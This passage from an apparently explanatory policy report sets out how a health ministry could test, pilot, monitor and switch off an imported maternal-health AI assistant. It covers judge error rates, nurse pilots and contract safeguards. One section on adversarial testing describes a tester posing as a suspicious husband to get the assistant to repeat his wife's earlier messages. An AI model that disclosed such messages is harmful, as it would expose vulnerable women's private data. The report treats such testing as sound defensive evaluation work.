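| Safe answers | 58 | 2,865 | 2,923 |
| **Total** | **120** | **2,880** | **3,000** |

Nearly half of the flagged answers are false alarms. The judge flags only 2% of safe answers, but there are so many safe answers that this comes to 58 false alarms. The judge also misses 15 unsafe answers, so the ministry would undercount the unsafe answers if it only subtracted the false alarms from the flagged total.

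The correction is very sensitive to specificity when failures are rare. Lowering the specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 would halve the corrected rate to 1.3%, while raising it to 0.99 would increase the rate to 3.8%. The ministry would have trouble telling which specificity is right, because four false alarms in 200 hand-checked safe answers are compatible with anything from about 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.95 the formula gives a negative rate, because it assumes more false alarms than the total number of flags the judge raised.

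A small team should therefore use the judge mainly to decide which answers people read. A midwife could check all 120 flagged answers and a random 300 of those the judge passed, which would take about 21 hours instead of 150. Her check would remove the false alarms, so she would need the random sample only to estimate how many unsafe answers the judge missed. On average, the sample would contain one or two of the 15 missed answers. If it contained none, up to about 1% of the passed answers could still be unsafe, so the overall rate of unsafe answers could be about 3%.

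The ministry needs to check the judge separately in Kiswahili, and should read more of the passed answers in that language if the judge turns out to be worse at it.

### Why attacks don't give a failure rate

The ministry should also try to make the assistant fail. For example, a tester could pretend to be a suspicious husband and ask it to repeat his wife's earlier messages. Testers choose attacks they expect to work, and nobody can draw a random sample of all the attacks people might invent. So if 60 of 200 attacks succeed, the ministry can't conclude that 30% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

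If one conversation in 5,000 contained an attack like these, 100,000 conversations would include 20 attacks, and a 30% success rate would cause about six failures. A 1% failure rate on ordinary questions would cause about 1,000. Combining the 200 attacks, 60 of which succeeded, with a test of 300 ordinary questions and three failures would give a failure rate of 12.6% (63 ÷ 500), which is neither the rate for attacks nor the rate for ordinary questions.

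The six could still do more damage than many ordinary mistakes, especially if one exposed thousands of women's messages. An attacker can also keep trying until something works and then tell others how, so one in 5,000 could quickly become one in 50. The ministry should report the attacks separately and ask how much skill and time each one took. It should also treat a successful attack as a fault to fix, even if the average failure rate is low.

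### A pilot with nurses

Suppose the assistant passes its tests, and the ministry tries it in six clinics for 20 working days. For the first ten days, nurses read each answer before it is sent. For the last ten, women get answers immediately and nurses read them later. At 25 conversations per clinic per day, the pilot covers 3,000 conversations and about 60 emergencies.

Sixty emergencies are too few to show that the assistant rarely misses one. Even if it missed none, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. But the pilot can show how quickly nurses respond to the assistant's alerts. If they respond to 45 of 60 within an hour, the true rate is probably between 63% and 84%. At least one alert in seven would then go unanswered for an hour, while the assistant might miss only 1% of emergencies. A late response doesn't always cause harm, since the assistant also tells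 the woman to go to hospital. But the ministry would probably help more women by changing who receives the alerts than by looking for a slightly better model.

The clinics in the pilot should include some with few staff and a poor internet connection, because the ministry would learn little about them from a pilot in the six best-run clinics. Nurses also tend to be more careful when they know the ministry is watching. The ministry could extend the pilot at two clinics without extra visits and see whether response times get worse.

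The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard requires agencies to test a system with diverse users in their real working conditions and then introduce it in phases. Once the system is in use, agencies must also monitor how well people and the system work together. The standard suggests interviewing users face to face and watching them use the system, because surveys, though cheap, reveal less.

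### Stopping, reporting and falling back

Before deployment, the ministry should decide what would make it switch the assistant off, because people may have reasons to defend the assistant once it is in use. One rule could be that if the assistant tells a woman with an emergency to stay at home and she comes to serious harm, the ministry pauses it until someone has found the cause.

Another rule could cover the overall rate of unsafe answers. Suppose the ministry accepts a rate of 1%, and a midwife reads 300 random conversations a week, which takes about two days. She would expect to find about three unsafe answers. If the ministry paused the assistant whenever she found eight or more, the chance of an unnecessary pause during the year would be about 45%. A threshold of ten would reduce that chance to about 5%. If the rate of unsafe answers suddenly rose to 5%, this threshold would still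 trigger a pause in the first week more than 90% of the time. A rise to 2% would usually not trigger the weekly rule, so the ministry should check the monthly total as well.

Someone must have the power to act on these rules. Australian agencies must name an accountable officer for each use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's contract template requires a "circuit-breaker" that the buyer can operate. The seller must stop the system immediately if it learns of an incident or hazard, and must immediately notify the buyer of incidents. The clause about incorrect or harmful answers in general is optional, but the ministry should include it because the seller may see a pattern of bad advice before anyone is hurt.

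Women need a way to report bad answers in Kiswahili, by phone or through a clinic, and a named official should pass their reports to the vendor. A lack of complaints may mean only that women don't know how to complain. The Australian standard suggests considering anonymous reporting channels and checking whether some groups aren't using the system at all.

The fallback doesn't have to replace the assistant completely. Ten nurses who each take 60 calls a day could answer 600 of the 5,000 daily questions. That would be enough for the 100 or so emergencies if an automatic message tells women with danger signs to call the nurses and everyone else to visit or wait. But women with ordinary questions may call too, which could delay the emergency calls, so the ministry should switch the assistant off for a day during the pilot to see whether the fallback works.

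For a longer outage, the ministry may need another model that has already passed the local tests. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3*, which advises on procurement for pilots, recommends keeping the ability to replace the system or host it elsewhere.

### After an update

A new model needs the full set of tests. A smaller change needs only the tests whose results it could plausibly affect, such as the Kiswahili questions after a change to the translation software. If the provider makes an urgent change overnight, nurses can go back to reading answers before they are sent, until the tests are complete.

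Asking the old and new versions the same questions makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose both answer 600 emergency questions, and the new version misses 14 that the old one got right but correctly answers four that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The ministry should keep the questions secret from the vendor and replace some each time.

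If a new model arrived every two months, six full tests a year would take 900 hours of reading by hand, or about half of one person's job. Using the judge to choose what people read would cut this to about 126 hours, if it flagged a similar number each time. The ministry could also stay on a fixed version for as long as the provider offers one, but it would miss any improvements in the meantime.

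*Navigating AI procurement*, from the Australian state government's Buying for Victoria, suggests reviewing AI risks periodically, for example every quarter. A model that lasted two months could be introduced and replaced between quarterly reviews, so an update should also trigger a test.

### How the official guidance compares

The Australian standard covers most of these steps and much more, including costs, accessibility and how to shut a system down. It applies whether an agency builds or buys a system. But it only recommends several checks that matter greatly for imported models, while the procedure here would require them.

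| Check | Australian standard |
|---|---|
| Testing with users in real conditions | Required |
| Phased introduction | Required |
| Continuity plan | Required |
| Periodic testing after launch | Required |
| Adversarial testing | Recommended |
| Comparing versions after a change | Recommended |
| Ability to return to the last stable version | Recommended |

Making version comparisons optional is reasonable for software that an agency controls, but harder to defend for a foreign model that the provider can change. The standard requires agencies to manage changes carefully, and suggests that they find out about automatic model updates and any options for disabling them. An agency could do both and still not learn whether a new version gives worse advice.

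Kenya's approach depends more on a national body. The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging* (2026) describes the draft policy as a framework for developing, deploying and using AI. Ogada (2026) reports in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* that the policy would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute to assess high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide deployment. People should also know when they are dealing with AI and be able to seek a review of important decisions.

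These rights would usefully add to the procedure. A national institute could also test a maternal-health assistant once on behalf of every county, which would save the counties a lot of repeated work. But the policy is a draft, and Kenya plans further legislation to give its safeguards legal force. India's experience suggests that a ministry might wait a long time for the institute. The ministry could start testing with its own midwives and hand over the test questions once the institute exists.

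### What the four positions would change

People who favour relying on foreign tests would cut most of the English work. They would probably accept the developer's results on suicide and newborns if a competent independent institute had confirmed them, and spend the saved hours on Kiswahili. They would also object to four weeks of grading before any woman benefits. That delay is a good reason to start the pilot early, with nurses reading every answer, but a weak reason to skip the Kiswahili tests.

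Supporters of local testing would have midwives use the assistant freely for a week before anyone wrote the list of five harms, because a list written first may leave out the most important one. That would take little time and could change every later step. They might also object to accepting the weapons finding if the foreign institute tested only in English. The ministry would do better to ask the institute which languages it used than to attempt the test itself.

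People who want to judge the institution would think that grading 3,000 answers gives far too much attention to the model. They would first inspect the clinics, settle who is liable for a wrong answer, and give women a right to a second opinion from a person. They could point to the pilot, in which slow responses affected many more emergencies than the assistant's mistakes did. If visits to a few clinics showed that nobody had time to answer alerts, the ministry could fix that or drop the project before paying to test the model.

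Joint testing would reduce the grading each ministry has to do. Suppose three ministries in countries where people speak Kiswahili want the same assistant. If each grades 1,000 answers under a common method, each midwife works about 50 hours instead of 150. The ministries could also share questions and compare results after every update. But Kiswahili, remedies and referral rules vary between countries, so each ministry would still need some questions of its own, and a test that found no problems in one country wouldn't prove that the assistant is safe in the others.

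### Where to start with almost no testers

A country that can't spare a midwife for four weeks should start with a test that takes two nurses an afternoon. The nurses write 30 emergency messages in the words their patients use, send them to the assistant and read the answers. If the assistant misses 10% of emergencies, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they see none, the true miss rate could still be near 10%, so the result wouldn't justify letting the assistant work unsupervised. But the test could let the ministry reject a very bad product before signing anything.

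Next, it should write the model version, notice of changes and an off switch into the contract, and keep the telephone line open. These steps need a lawyer and an administrator more than a tester. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit, says in *Buying AI and AI in procurement* that it offers governments training and help with drafting tenders, scoping contracts and managing vendors. It can also put them in touch with governments that have bought AI before, one of which may already have test questions to share.

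Until someone has done the fuller tests, nurses should read every answer before it reaches a patient. If the clinics don't have enough nurses for that, the ministry could limit the assistant to appointment reminders and clinic opening hours. Even then, every message should tell women with danger signs to call the line or go to hospital, because some of them will write to the assistant about an emergency anyway.
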